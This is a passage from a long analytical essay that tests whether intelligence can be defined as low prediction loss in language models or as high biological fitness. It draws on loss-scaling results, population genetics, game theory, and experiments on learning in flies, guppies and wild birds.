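Kaplan also warns that a company could deliberately change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stays just as strong, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). For example, suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, and an engineer makes the model less confident, lowering that probability to 0.6. The loss on that token rises from 0.22 to 0.51, but the correct token is still the most probable one. If the model always writes the most probable token, and the engineer preserves the ranking of tokens everywhere else too, its answers don't change.

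### Learning to play badly

A model can also lower its loss by learning things that don't make it better at anything people want it to do. The forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* imagines training a model to predict the moves in every recorded chess game. The model would learn how good players win, but also how weak players lose and which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. The post estimates that the records fill several gigabytes, whereas the chess program Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, fits into 3 or 4 megabytes. Most of what the model could learn from the records therefore wouldn't help it win.

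A small calculation supports the post. Suppose that in some position 70 percent of players make the same blunder and the other 30 percent find the best move. A model that predicts exactly these percentages has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 99 percent to the best move and 1 percent to the blunder has an average loss of 3.23, even though it plays much better chess.

Getting a low loss and choosing good moves are different achievements, but the example doesn't show that a good predictor plays badly. A teacher who can predict her pupils' mistakes often knows the right answers too, and according to the post itself, a language model may play better if the user tells it to imitate the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

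Predicting text also differs from knowing the truth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. For example, many people have written that humans use only 10 percent of their brains. To predict such texts well, a model has to predict the myth, whether or not it has learned that the myth is false.

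The post goes further and claims that models trained this way can never become superintelligent. It relies partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't apply here, just as it doesn't apply to the Legg–Hutter measure, because people care about some tasks more than others. The post also contrasts a language model with a seven-year-old, who learns from an addition problem but ignores a calculus problem, while the model has to try to predict both. This is a good reason to expect the model to learn inefficiently, but an inefficient learner with enough data and computing power can still learn a great deal.

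The post predicts that useful abilities will level off even as loss continues to fall, and that models will keep failing at new and difficult problems. The second prediction was wrong. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. The post dismissed success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, because similar problems might have been in the training data. That explanation is much weaker for open problems, since nobody had written down the solutions. Familiar methods may have been enough to solve some of them, but mathematicians knew those methods and still hadn't solved the problems.

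The first part also fits OpenAI's record badly. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, abilities improved greatly while loss hardly changed. This supports the post's title, since loss and ability did not change together, but it is nearly the opposite of the forecast.

The author could reply that the forecast was about learning from text, and that reinforcement learning made the difference. But the author also rejected reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, arguing that the model is "already stupid" by then. A commenter pointed out that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and suggested training models on their own successful solutions, which is closer to how the reasoning models were trained.

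The post also predicts, more narrowly, that newer models will barely improve at unfamiliar games at least as complex as chess. Success in mathematics doesn't settle this, because a player has to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, whereas a mathematician can draw on centuries of published work.

### Indicator, cause or definition?

Loss is a good indicator of ability when little else varies. Du et al. (2024) compared models that differed in size and amount of training data but had the same data source, tokenizer and type of network. Models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve. Pachocki describes the same pattern on a much larger scale.

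The relationship between loss and task performance is less dependable when conditions change. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless experimental changes could completely alter the trend. An average over many tasks may be steadier than any one of them, but Kaplan's figures show that even a broad index can change a lot while loss stays the same.

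Training to reduce loss clearly produced many of the abilities of language models. Nobody wrote rules for conversation into GPT-3.5, for example. It is harder to say how much of a particular advance came from lower loss. Mowshowitz points out that the breakthrough in mathematics coincided with a lower loss, but that everything else was improving too. A fair test would give two base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and then compare them on the same problems. Even if the model with the lower loss did better, whatever it had learned about mathematics would have caused both the better results and the lower loss.

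A definition of intelligence has to hold in every case, including people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared how well people and language models predict the next token of a text. The people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which could not reliably add two-digit numbers. If low prediction loss defined intelligence, that model would have been more intelligent than the people it outperformed.

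## Does evolution maximise a fitness function that could define intelligence?

Defining intelligence by biological fitness would at least avoid ranking a small language model above the people it outpredicted, because language models leave no offspring. In *What is intelligence in the context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) writes, "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive." On this view, an instinct that serves an animal well is no less intelligent than reasoning, and every living species is smart enough for its niche, while a machine that doesn't maintain itself has only the intelligence of the people who design or use it. Brooks's standard for robots, maintaining life and reproducing, is similar.

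Psychologists more often speak of adaptation. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) observes that definitions of intelligence typically refer to "adaptation to the environment". He argues that such a definition would need to be based on evolutionary theory and take account of culture.

The best argument for these definitions is that they apply to every organism and don't take humans as the standard. Psychologists designed intelligence tests for people, and Bruiger points out that humans still choose the tasks and rewards when they test other animals. But octopuses and humans both have to stay alive. Fitness also seems to solve the Legg–Hutter measure's problem of how to weight environments. Nobody has to choose a programming language to decide how much each environment counts, because an organism's surroundings already determine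 how often it meets a frost or a predator.

However, "adaptation" can mean two things. An individual adapts when it changes its behaviour, as a commuter does when a road is closed. A population adapts when some types outbreed others. Dark moths became common in industrial England because soot hid them from birds, which didn't require any moth to learn. Sternberg (1984) meant individual adaptation when he defined intelligent behaviour as purposively adapting to, shaping and selecting the environments relevant to one's life. His definition is therefore based on fitness only if adaptable individuals also leave more descendants. His later paper discusses why a species that seems so intelligent is so destructive to itself. One explanation it considers is that general intelligence has nothing to do with biological adaptation.

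Bruiger's version depends directly on survival. For fitness to play the same role as a machine's loss function, it has to be more than a record of which organisms survived. It should also be the same measure for different organisms, and selection should increase it.

### Luck and ability

The biologist C. H. Waddington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". If fitness just means leaving more offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. Bruiger's definition is open to the same objection, and he accepts it, calling all living things "tautologically successful" and therefore intelligent. But then crows' intelligence can't explain why they survive, because surviving is what makes them count as intelligent.

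Counting actual offspring also rewards luck. *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) gives the example of a bird that happens to eat a well-camouflaged butterfly before the butterfly can breed, while a conspicuous one survives by chance. The conspicuous butterfly is fitter by a simple count of offspring.

Susan Mills and John Beatty answered both problems in 1979 by treating fitness as a propensity, a tendency to leave offspring that an organism has because of its physical traits. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and a camouflaged butterfly can likewise be fit even if it dies young. If butterflies like it have a 60 percent chance of leaving four offspring and a 40 percent chance of leaving none, its fitness is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, however many it actually leaves. The claim that the fittest leave the most offspring is then no longer true by definition,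 because a fitter organism can leave fewer offspring than a less fit one.

The expected number of offspring isn't quite the right propensity. A mare that mates only with donkeys may have as many foals as any other mare, but mules are almost always sterile, so she will have no grandchildren. Sober (2001), in *Two faces of fitness*, discusses how many generations to count, and notes that Beatty later criticised the propensity view he had championed. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends that view by including the number of generations and the particular environment and population in the definition.

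This reply answers the charge of circularity. It also improves the survival definition, because a clever mouse that dies in a flood no longer counts as stupid. But Bruiger can't then infer that everything alive is intelligent, since some living things have little ability to survive and have just been lucky so far.

Another problem, which the propensity reply makes easier to see, is that intelligence would be an input to the fitness function, whereas fitness is the output. *Fitness as a function* treats an organism's reproductive success as depending on its adaptive capacities and its environment, and intelligence would be one of many such capacities.

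### One measure for every organism?

In 2004 the philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that no single definition of fitness serves all of evolutionary theory. Biologists use the word for two ideas. One, from Darwin, is how well an organism suits its conditions of life. The other, from population genetics, is a number used to calculate how the shares of different types in a population will change. They argued that no general rule derives this number from how well an organism suits its conditions, because the right number depends on how the organism lives and breeds.

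Lifetime number of offspring does not by itself determine which type spreads, partly because timing matters. Suppose early breeders reproduce at age one and late breeders at age two, and each individual leaves two offspring and then dies. After two years, one early breeder has become four and one late breeder has become two. If each individual instead leaves half an offspring on average, after two years the early breeders have fallen to a quarter of their original number and the late breeders to half. Early breeding is therefore an advantage when the population is growing and a disadvantage when it is shrinking, even though both types leave the same number of offspring over a lifetime.

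When the weather varies from year to year, fitness has to be calculated differently, by averaging the logarithm of the number of offspring. If good and bad years alternate, a type that leaves 3 offspring per individual in good years and 0.3 in bad ones has an average of 1.65. But its numbers are multiplied by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 every two years, so it shrinks by 10 percent in that time and loses to a type that always leaves 1.1. Sex complicates the count further, because offspring may not belong to their parent's type. When two people who each carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene have a child, the child has only a 50 percent chance of also carrying exactly one copy.

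*Unity of fitness* (Abrams, 2009) proposes a way to restore a single definition. When the aim is to explain which type ended up better represented after some interval, type A is fitter than type B if A is the more likely of the two to have increased its share more by the end. This definition covers all these cases because it refers to the result that the different formulas are meant to predict. But the answer now depends on the interval. The type with 3 and 0.3 offspring is fitter over a single good year and less fit over the next two. That is acceptable in biology, where the researcher has a particular change to explain, but it would be strange to call a crow more intelligent than its neighbour over one year and less intelligent over two.

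Abrams compares types within a population, but a definition of intelligence should also let us compare a crow with a grass. Fitness helps very little with this, because stable populations of crows and of grasses have the same average fitness. In any stable population, each individual leaves one replacement on average, counting a child with two parents as half for each.

*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* compares species by several other measures. *Pelagibacter communis*, an ocean bacterium with about 10²⁸ members, ranks first by number of individuals. Trees probably rank first by weight, and algae and grasses by the energy that flows through them. A commenter proposes counting the energy that a species controls, including its power stations and car engines, which puts humans first. Comparing different species therefore requires a choice of weights, which fitness seemed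 to make unnecessary.

### Does selection always raise fitness?

Ecologists often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, while many population geneticists doubt it. Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that people on both sides conflate different claims. One is that fitness is at a peak whenever evolution reaches an equilibrium. Another is that selection always raises fitness along the way. Neither implies the other, because a population could settle only at peaks but sometimes lose fitness on the way there, or it could gain fitness steadily and stop before reaching a peak. Birch also distinguishes maximising a population's average fitness from each individual maximising its own.

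Both claims about the average hold in some simple models, with a single gene, random mating and fixed effects on survival. Even then, most individuals may have less than the highest fitness. Suppose that in a malarial region, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have a relative fitness of 1 because they resist malaria. People with no copies have 0.9, and people with two have 0.2 because they get sickle-cell disease. Selection brings the population to a stable point where one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle-cell version. Average fitness is then 0.911, the highest it can be, but 79 percent of newborns have no protection from malaria and about 1 percent have sickle-cell disease.

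The claims fail badly when an individual's fitness depends on what others do. Imagine animals that meet in pairs, and let the payoff be the number of offspring. Cooperators earn 3 from each other and 0 from defectors, while defectors earn 5 from cooperators and 1 from each other. If 90 percent of the population cooperates, then

cooperator's average = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defector's average = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

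population average = 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89

Defectors leave more offspring, so their share grows. As it grows, everyone meets more defectors, and the average falls.

| Generation | Cooperators | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Average fitness ends at 1, the lowest it can be for any mixture of the two types. Selection alone caused the fall, by favouring the fitter type in every generation. If defectors got 0.9 from each other instead of 1, selection would drive the whole population to extinction.

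Something similar happens in nature. Sotala (2023) retells a textbook example in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. In a population of bushes that bear plenty of fruit, some evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which die and leave more water and nutrients for the taller plants. Once every bush has become a tree, they shade one another, and each uses resources to grow its trunk that it could have used to grow fruit.

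Average fitness can fall even though the geneticist R. A. Fisher proved in 1930 that the change in average fitness due to changing gene frequencies equals a variance, which can't be negative. According to Birch, the theorem is correct but covers only the part of the change that would occur if each gene kept its present effect on fitness while selection altered how common the gene is. In the cooperators' case, the payoff from defecting falls as defectors spread, which the theorem doesn't cover. Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that average fitness can also fall when two genes interact, even if no individual's fitness depends on what others do.

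The claim about individuals is easier to defend. When everyone defects, each animal is doing the best it can, because a lone cooperator would get nothing. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, accepts it as a meaningful kind of maximisation, though average fitness is rarely highest at such a point and is sometimes lowest. Peter Hammerstein has argued that the end points of evolution are all Nash equilibria, since mutation eventually removes genetic obstacles such as the one in the sickle-cell case. Birch replies that this doesn't show that populations reliably reach these end points, because the environment may change first. He doubts that theory alone can establish any universal principle of maximisation, and recommends looking for the conditions under which selection did maximise fitness for a particular trait.

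The either/or argument depends on the premise that natural selection produced intelligence by favouring fitness. That premise remains true if "favouring fitness" means that fitter types spread at the expense of their rivals. But beating one's present rivals is different from scoring well on a fixed scale. If training lowers a model's loss on a fixed text, the model predicts that text better than before. After eight rounds of selection, however, the animals in generation 8 leave barely a third as many offspring as their ancestors did.

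### Evolution without a written score

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tested whether an evolutionary algorithm could keep going without the fitness function that a programmer normally writes for it.

The agents in Genesis have genomes of varying length, and longer genomes carry a larger penalty. The basic penalty is 0.005 times the length to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the length multiplies it by eight. Agents that exceed limits on resources die. Among the survivors, one agent beats another if it is at least as good at using energy, gathering resources and keeping its interactions stable, and better at one or more of these. A regulator tightens or loosens the limits to keep 70 to 90 percent of the population viable. Another mechanism thins out dominant lineages and brings back stored genomes when novelty runs low.

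Sharma ran 12 populations of 512 agents for 10,000 generations each, removing the external fitness function in stages. Seven populations remained active, meaning that typically at least a tenth of the changes to their genomes lasted more than 500 generations. Four comparison methods, including random search, did worse. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 83 percent. Without either the regulator or the mechanism that restores novelty, more than 90 percent of runs failed.

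Evolution can therefore go on without a single number to maximise, at least on a computer. But Genesis still differs from natural evolution, because Sharma chose the three abilities on which agents compete and the share that should stay viable. These choices impose a designer's partial ranking, even though it is never reduced to one score.

Genesis had no written score, which made it more like natural selection, but its agents didn't evolve anything like intelligence either. In all seven successful runs, the complexity of the agents' features stopped rising at about the same level. Sharma then let agents release a lasting chemical into their surroundings, hoping that they would become more complex if they could shape their own environment. Over a million generations in total, their behaviour was no more complex than in control runs where agents incurred the penalty for releasing the chemical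 but released nothing.

### The moth breeder

Sotala argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection acts, not its goal. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a gene for pale wings, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 genes to the next generation, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600.

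fitness of the pale version = 5,400 / 120 = 45

fitness of the dark version = 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder wanted pale moths, and the two numbers measure how strongly the breeder selected for them, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fit moths. Sotala thinks the same holds when birds do the selecting. Selection favoured dark moths while English cities were sooty and pale ones when the air cleared, so what it favours changes with the surroundings. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and reaches a similar view. Under each definition, fitness can measure the intensity of selection, which is why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

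A commenter objects that the breeder, unlike the birds, picks a colour and arranges for moths of that colour to survive. In a sooty city, the soot determines which moths survive, and the colour follows from that. Survival and reproduction are then closer to being the target than any colour is. Another reply to Sotala is that a rule such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur otherwise" is useful in both cold and warm climates. Adding more conditions eventually turns fitness into one enormous rule that selection favours everywhere.

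Sotala answers with the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which was always rewarded for winning, whatever tactics it used. Selection, by contrast, has favoured opposite traits at different times in some bacteria. These bacteria make a toxin that kills their rivals and an antidote that protects them from it. Once only immune bacteria are left, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless, so selection removes that too, and the toxin becomes useful again.

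The critics are right that one description, "leave more descendants than your rivals", fits the whole cycle, but only because it omits the specifics, which depend on the surroundings. The dispute hardly matters for a definition of intelligence. High fitness means that selection favoured some trait of an organism, but that trait need not be intelligence, and in the moths it was wing colour.

### Fitness as a prediction

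Luís Bettencourt of the University of Chicago and his colleagues, one of whom works at Oxford, would redefine fitness so that the surroundings are part of it. They use the likelihood, a term from statistics for the probability that a hypothesis gives to what actually happened. In their definition, each type of organism corresponds to a hypothesis about its environment:

fitness of a type in state e = α(e) × p(e | type)

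Here e is a state of the environment, such as a wet season, p(e | type) is the probability that the type in effect gives to that state, and α(e) sets how many offspring are available. In an example with their numbers, one plant doubles in wet seasons and halves in dry ones, and another does the reverse. If α is 2.5 in both seasons, the first plant gives a wet season a probability of 0.8, since 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, and a dry season 0.2, since 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

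If the plants start out equally common, one wet season raises the wet-season plant's share to 80 percent. Similarly, if two hypotheses start out equally likely, and an event has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, observing that event raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 80 percent. The results match exactly because the formula for natural selection among such types has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

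Over many seasons, a type's growth depends on its average logarithm:

growth rate = ln α − average of (−ln p)

The last term is a cross-entropy loss, as in language models. If seven seasons in ten are wet, the wet-season plant has an average loss of 0.64 and its population grows by 32 percent a season. The other plant has a loss of 1.19 and its population shrinks by 24 percent. So in this case a rule converts prediction loss into offspring, which the either/or definition seemed to lack. But the rule applies only to a type's loss on its own environment, and it needs a value for α. A language model's loss on a page of text has no corresponding α, so we can't use the rule to judge whether a crow is more intelligent than the model.

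The definition avoids circularity because one can work out a type's fitness from its traits and the weather before anything breeds. Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that the match with Bayes' theorem is exact only for asexual organisms under pure selection, and that their long-run results assume a stable environment. Even under those conditions, their claim that selection makes the population mirror the environment is doubtful. After ten seasons, seven of them wet, the wet-season plant has multiplied by 16 and the other has shrunk to a sixteenth. If the population mirrored the environment, the wet-season plant would settle at 70 percent, but it is on its way to taking over completely.

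Social behaviour is harder to describe as Bayesian updating. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) notes that Bayesian updating is an especially simple case of selection, because a hypothesis doesn't predict worse when more people believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors do worse as they become more common, but they always earn more than cooperators who meet the same kind of partner (5 against 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 against 0 if the partner defects). These payoffs can't simply be treated as the probabilities each type assigns to events, because each type's probabilities must add up to 1, so no type can assign a higher probability than another to every event. Bettencourt and colleagues apply their method to games of this kind, but keeping the probabilities consistent would require adding an event that never occurs and assuming that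 cooperators assign some probability to it.

Even where the mathematics works, it does not show that evolution learns as an intelligent system does. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) suggests that evolution may be more like a tracking algorithm, which follows a changing situation without making full use of what happened before. The plants themselves also make no predictions. The probability of 0.8 describes how well a plant's roots and leaves suit the rain. A human forecaster who expected rain could change her mind after three dry seasons, but a wet-season plant would grow the same way all its life.

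## Do more intelligent organisms have higher fitness?

If intelligence were the same thing as fitness, no animal could become more intelligent without also becoming fitter. Biologists have tested something close to this by breeding animals for better learning or bigger brains and measuring how well they survive and reproduce. Others have given learning tests to wild animals and counted the young they raised. Learning is only part of intelligence, and brain size is only a rough guide to it. But other things being equal, most people would say an animal is more intelligent if it learns faster and remembers longer.

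### Breeding better learners

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, let flies lay eggs on two foods with different flavours, one of which also contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the flies both flavours without the quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more offspring. From about the fifteenth of the experiment's 51 generations, the flies were much better at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter.

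Good learners were fitter in that laboratory because the researchers had arranged it so, and they lost their advantage in a different environment. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that larvae from these populations did worse than larvae from control populations when competing for scarce food. The larvae didn't need to learn anything to compete, so the disadvantage seems to come with the ability itself.

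Selection can also improve fitness while making learning worse. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) describes fly populations that lost some of their ability to learn as they adapted to poor food over many generations. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that young flies from long-lived populations had almost 40 percent less learning ability, though the difference disappeared with age. If fitness defined intelligence, the flies that adapted to poor food would have become more intelligent in that environment as they got worse at learning.

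Other experiments suggest that learning can reduce fitness only slightly, or even increase it. In *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects, became fast learners within ten generations of selective breeding. The researchers checked lifespan, fat reserves and egg numbers, among other things, and found only modest drawbacks. The New York Times (2014) reported that male fruit flies became worse at learning after a few dozen generations of enforced monogamy. Males normally fight off rivals and court several females, so learning may have helped them compete for mates.

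In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. They started with three sets of 75 pairs. They had to dissect a guppy to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first, then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their length. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 percent in relative brain size. Large-brained females did better on a learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

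Biologists disagree about whether the larger brains made the fish better learners. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted it, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their own interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* later tested 96 females from the seventh generation, repeatedly switching which choice earned food, and found no difference in how the two kinds of fish learned.

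Larger brains helped female guppies avoid being eaten. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams and added a predatory pike cichlid to each stream six weeks later. About 13 weeks after that, 50.2 percent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6 percent of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no clear difference to the survival of males, perhaps because large-brained males are also more colourful and so easier to see.

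Suppose a female's fitness is her chance of surviving multiplied by the number of young she has if she survives. The large-brained females' chance of surviving was 1.15 times as high, so they would be fitter unless they had at least about 13 percent fewer young. But before the predators arrived, brain size made no difference to survival. In a stream without predators, having even slightly fewer young would therefore make the large-brained females less fit, although their brains would be the same.

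### Testing wild animals

Selective breeding experiments can show cause and effect, but captive animals don't face the usual dangers of the wild. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups. One test measured self-control by putting cheese inside a clear tube, so that the bird could reach the cheese only through the open ends. In others, the bird had to learn which shade of blue lid covered the food, adjust when the researchers switched the shades, and remember which of eight wells held the food.

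Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 64.6 percent of the variation in their scores. Among the 22 females whose breeding the researchers could follow, those with higher overall scores raised more young to independence each year. Birds in larger groups also did better on the tests, but the link between females' scores and the number of young they raised remained after accounting for group size.

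Smulders (*Smarter through group living?*, 2018) asks whether the common factor was mental ability or motivation, since a more motivated bird might do better on every test. Ashton and colleagues found no link between adults' scores and their fear of new objects or their efficiency at finding food, which makes some explanations of this kind less likely. But they did not change any bird's abilities, so something else could have improved both test scores and breeding success.

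Some of the same researchers found the opposite in southern pied babblers. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (Soravia, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports similar tests on 38 of these birds in the Kalahari. One factor again accounted for most of the variation (59.5 percent), but birds with lower scores produced more fledglings per year. The researchers see a trade-off between mental ability and reproduction. But much of the breeding, recorded over more than ten years, came before the tests, so raising many young may instead have lowered the birds' scores.

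Pheasants that learn quickly can be less likely to survive. In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) taught one year's chicks to find mealworms by location and the next year's by colour, then reversed which choice earned the food. They released the birds into the wild at ten weeks old and had usable results for 154 of them. Birds that were slow to adjust to the reversal were more likely to be alive at four months. They had also explored less as chicks, which may have kept them away from foxes. Heavy birds were more likely to survive if they had learned the original rule quickly, and light birds if they had learned it slowly.

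The result can also depend on which ability researchers measure. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) studied 143 wild mice. Those that were better at problem-solving and self-control tended to survive longer, but a combined score for general intelligence was not linked to survival.

*How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of 26 species, which tested 211 possible links between mental performance and some measure of fitness.

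| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant link | 149 | 71% |
| Better performers did better | 48 | 23% |
| Better performers did worse | 14 | 7% |

If no real links existed, about 11 results would still be significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, split roughly evenly between positive and negative. The reviewers found 62, mostly positive, so mental ability probably does help some animals. But journals tend to prefer positive findings, and larger studies were less likely to find a link, which suggests that some of the published links are flukes. More than two-thirds of the significant links were also restricted in some way, for example to one sex.

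The 149 other results don't rule out an effect of ability. Madden and colleagues counted results instead of combining effect sizes, because they doubted that a formal meta-analysis would be reliable. None of the studies measured an animal's total contribution to later generations. According to *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, most studies of this kind last only two or three years, so they can easily miss the rare drought or cold winter in which ability matters most. If selection has already spread a useful ability to every member of a species, comparing its members won't reveal the benefit either.

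*The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* suggests that links between intelligence and fitness may also be hard to find because, in social species, many animals benefit from the decisions of a few skilled ones. If one bird works out where the food is and the whole flock follows, the followers eat as well as the leader, so measuring intelligence by fitness would give them all the same score.

The fitness definition becomes circular, like Bruiger's, if its defenders reject all of these tests and call the animals with the highest fitness intelligent however badly they perform. Intelligence and fitness would then be linked by definition, so Ashton and colleagues could not have discovered a link by counting fledglings.

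### Lineages that last

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that the fossil record gives little evidence that general intelligence, meaning flexible thinking across many kinds of problem, helps lineages survive for millions of years. Such a benefit might not be visible over a few breeding seasons. Cyanobacteria have existed for roughly 3 billion years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, but *Homo sapiens* for only about 300,000.

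The comparison is unfair because it sets whole groups of species against one species, humans. Horseshoe crabs as a group are about 450 million years old, but none of the four living species is nearly that old. Humans also belong to an old group, the mammals, which has existed for more than 200 million years. And because humans and cyanobacteria share ancestors, their lineages are equally old.

Klotz also chose groups that survived, as he acknowledges. Trilobites lasted about 270 million years without general intelligence and then died out, as did most other groups that have ever lived. We can compare them with only one generally intelligent species, which still exists. But a lineage can last an extremely long time without general intelligence, which counts against defining intelligence by persistence.

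Klotz's evidence from mass extinctions is weaker. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 percent of species, and the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, or live in burrows or water. Klotz finds it significant that palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. But he also says the analyses he cites didn't include mental complexity as a variable, so they can't show whether it helped.

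Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it, for example through nuclear war and engineered diseases. He sees this as a reason for caution about building artificial general intelligence. Humans may well be unusual in how quickly they have created such dangers, but a population can destroy itself without intelligence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a slightly lower payoff for mutual defection was enough for selection to drive the whole population extinct.

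Other comparisons between species suggest that large brains help animals cope with change, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis proposes. Kotrschal and colleagues (2015) summarise studies which found that bird species with larger brains survive better in the wild and are better at colonising cities. When people introduce mammals, birds or reptiles to a new place, larger-brained species are more likely to establish themselves, though this does not hold for fish.

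Large brains can still put a species at risk. Klotz cites a 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that larger-brained mammals are in greater danger of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. A clever animal may be good at escaping new dangers, but its species recovers slowly from deaths. The finding may apply more to the present than to the whole history of mammals, since people cause most of today's threats.

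### Bacteria and a childless inventor

The fitness definition is too weak because bacteria can meet it without being intelligent. Suppose a patient takes an antibiotic, and one bacterium has a mutation that stops the drug from binding to it. The mutant senses and moves no differently from its rivals, but its fitness in that patient is far higher, and its descendants soon take over. Even if all bacteria have a trace of intelligence, there is no reason to think that the mutant has more of it.

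The definition is also too strong. If an inventor has a vasectomy at 30, the number of children he can expect to have from then on falls almost to zero, but he can still solve all the problems he could solve before. Nikola Tesla, who invented an alternating-current motor, had no children, but that alone doesn't show that his fitness was low. Fitness is the expected number of children, not the actual number, and he might have been able to have them.

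Defenders of the fitness definition could appeal to inclusive fitness, since an inventor who supports his sister's children may help to pass on many of the genes he carries. But his invention doesn't make his genes more common if he has no living relatives or if it helps every family equally. For example, a vaccine that saved everyone would be a great achievement but would give its inventor no advantage in fitness.

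A definition that requires either high fitness or low loss still excludes the inventor, because his fitness is low and nobody trained his brain to reduce a loss that people had written down. Counting his ancestors' fitness would include him, but it would also include every grass, since the ancestors of grasses were also fit enough to have descendants.

A machine that does not reproduce also fails the fitness condition, however capable it is. If we treat copies of a program as its offspring, a computer worm, which spreads by copying itself across a network, could count as more intelligent than a language model that runs on a few machines. Making a second copy of the language model would also double its offspring without improving its answers.

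### Counting only some kinds of success

A natural fix is to count only fitness gained through behaviour. This excludes the drug-resistant mutant and the seed with a thicker coat, but it still includes bacteria that swim towards food and would give a gazelle credit for running fast. Anyone who adopts this fix also accepts that two organisms with the same fitness can differ in intelligence because they achieved that fitness in different ways.

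Counting only gains made through learning is more promising:

gain from learning = fitness with learning − fitness if the animal could not learn

Biologists can estimate at least part of this. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* cites work by Reuven Dukas and Elizabeth Bernays in which grasshoppers that learned better grew faster than non-learners. The formula doesn't count strong legs or drug resistance, and a grass scores zero unless it can learn.

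But the score still depends on where the animal lives. Suppose two identical mice each raise four young. One lives where the food moves every day and would raise only one without learning, so its score is 3. The other always finds food in the same place and would raise four even without learning, so its score is 0. The score can even be negative, for example if a pheasant quickly learns a new feeding place and a fox kills it on the way there. The childless inventor still scores zero for anything he learned after his vasectomy.

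Defenders of the fitness definition could require everyone to measure fitness in the environment where the species evolved. This would resolve the case of the mouse whose food never moves, if its ancestors had to search for theirs. The babblers would still be a problem, because they lived in their natural habitat and those that did better on the tests produced fewer fledglings. A language model has no ancestral environment, so defenders would have to choose one, and the fitness definition was supposed to make such choices unnecessary.

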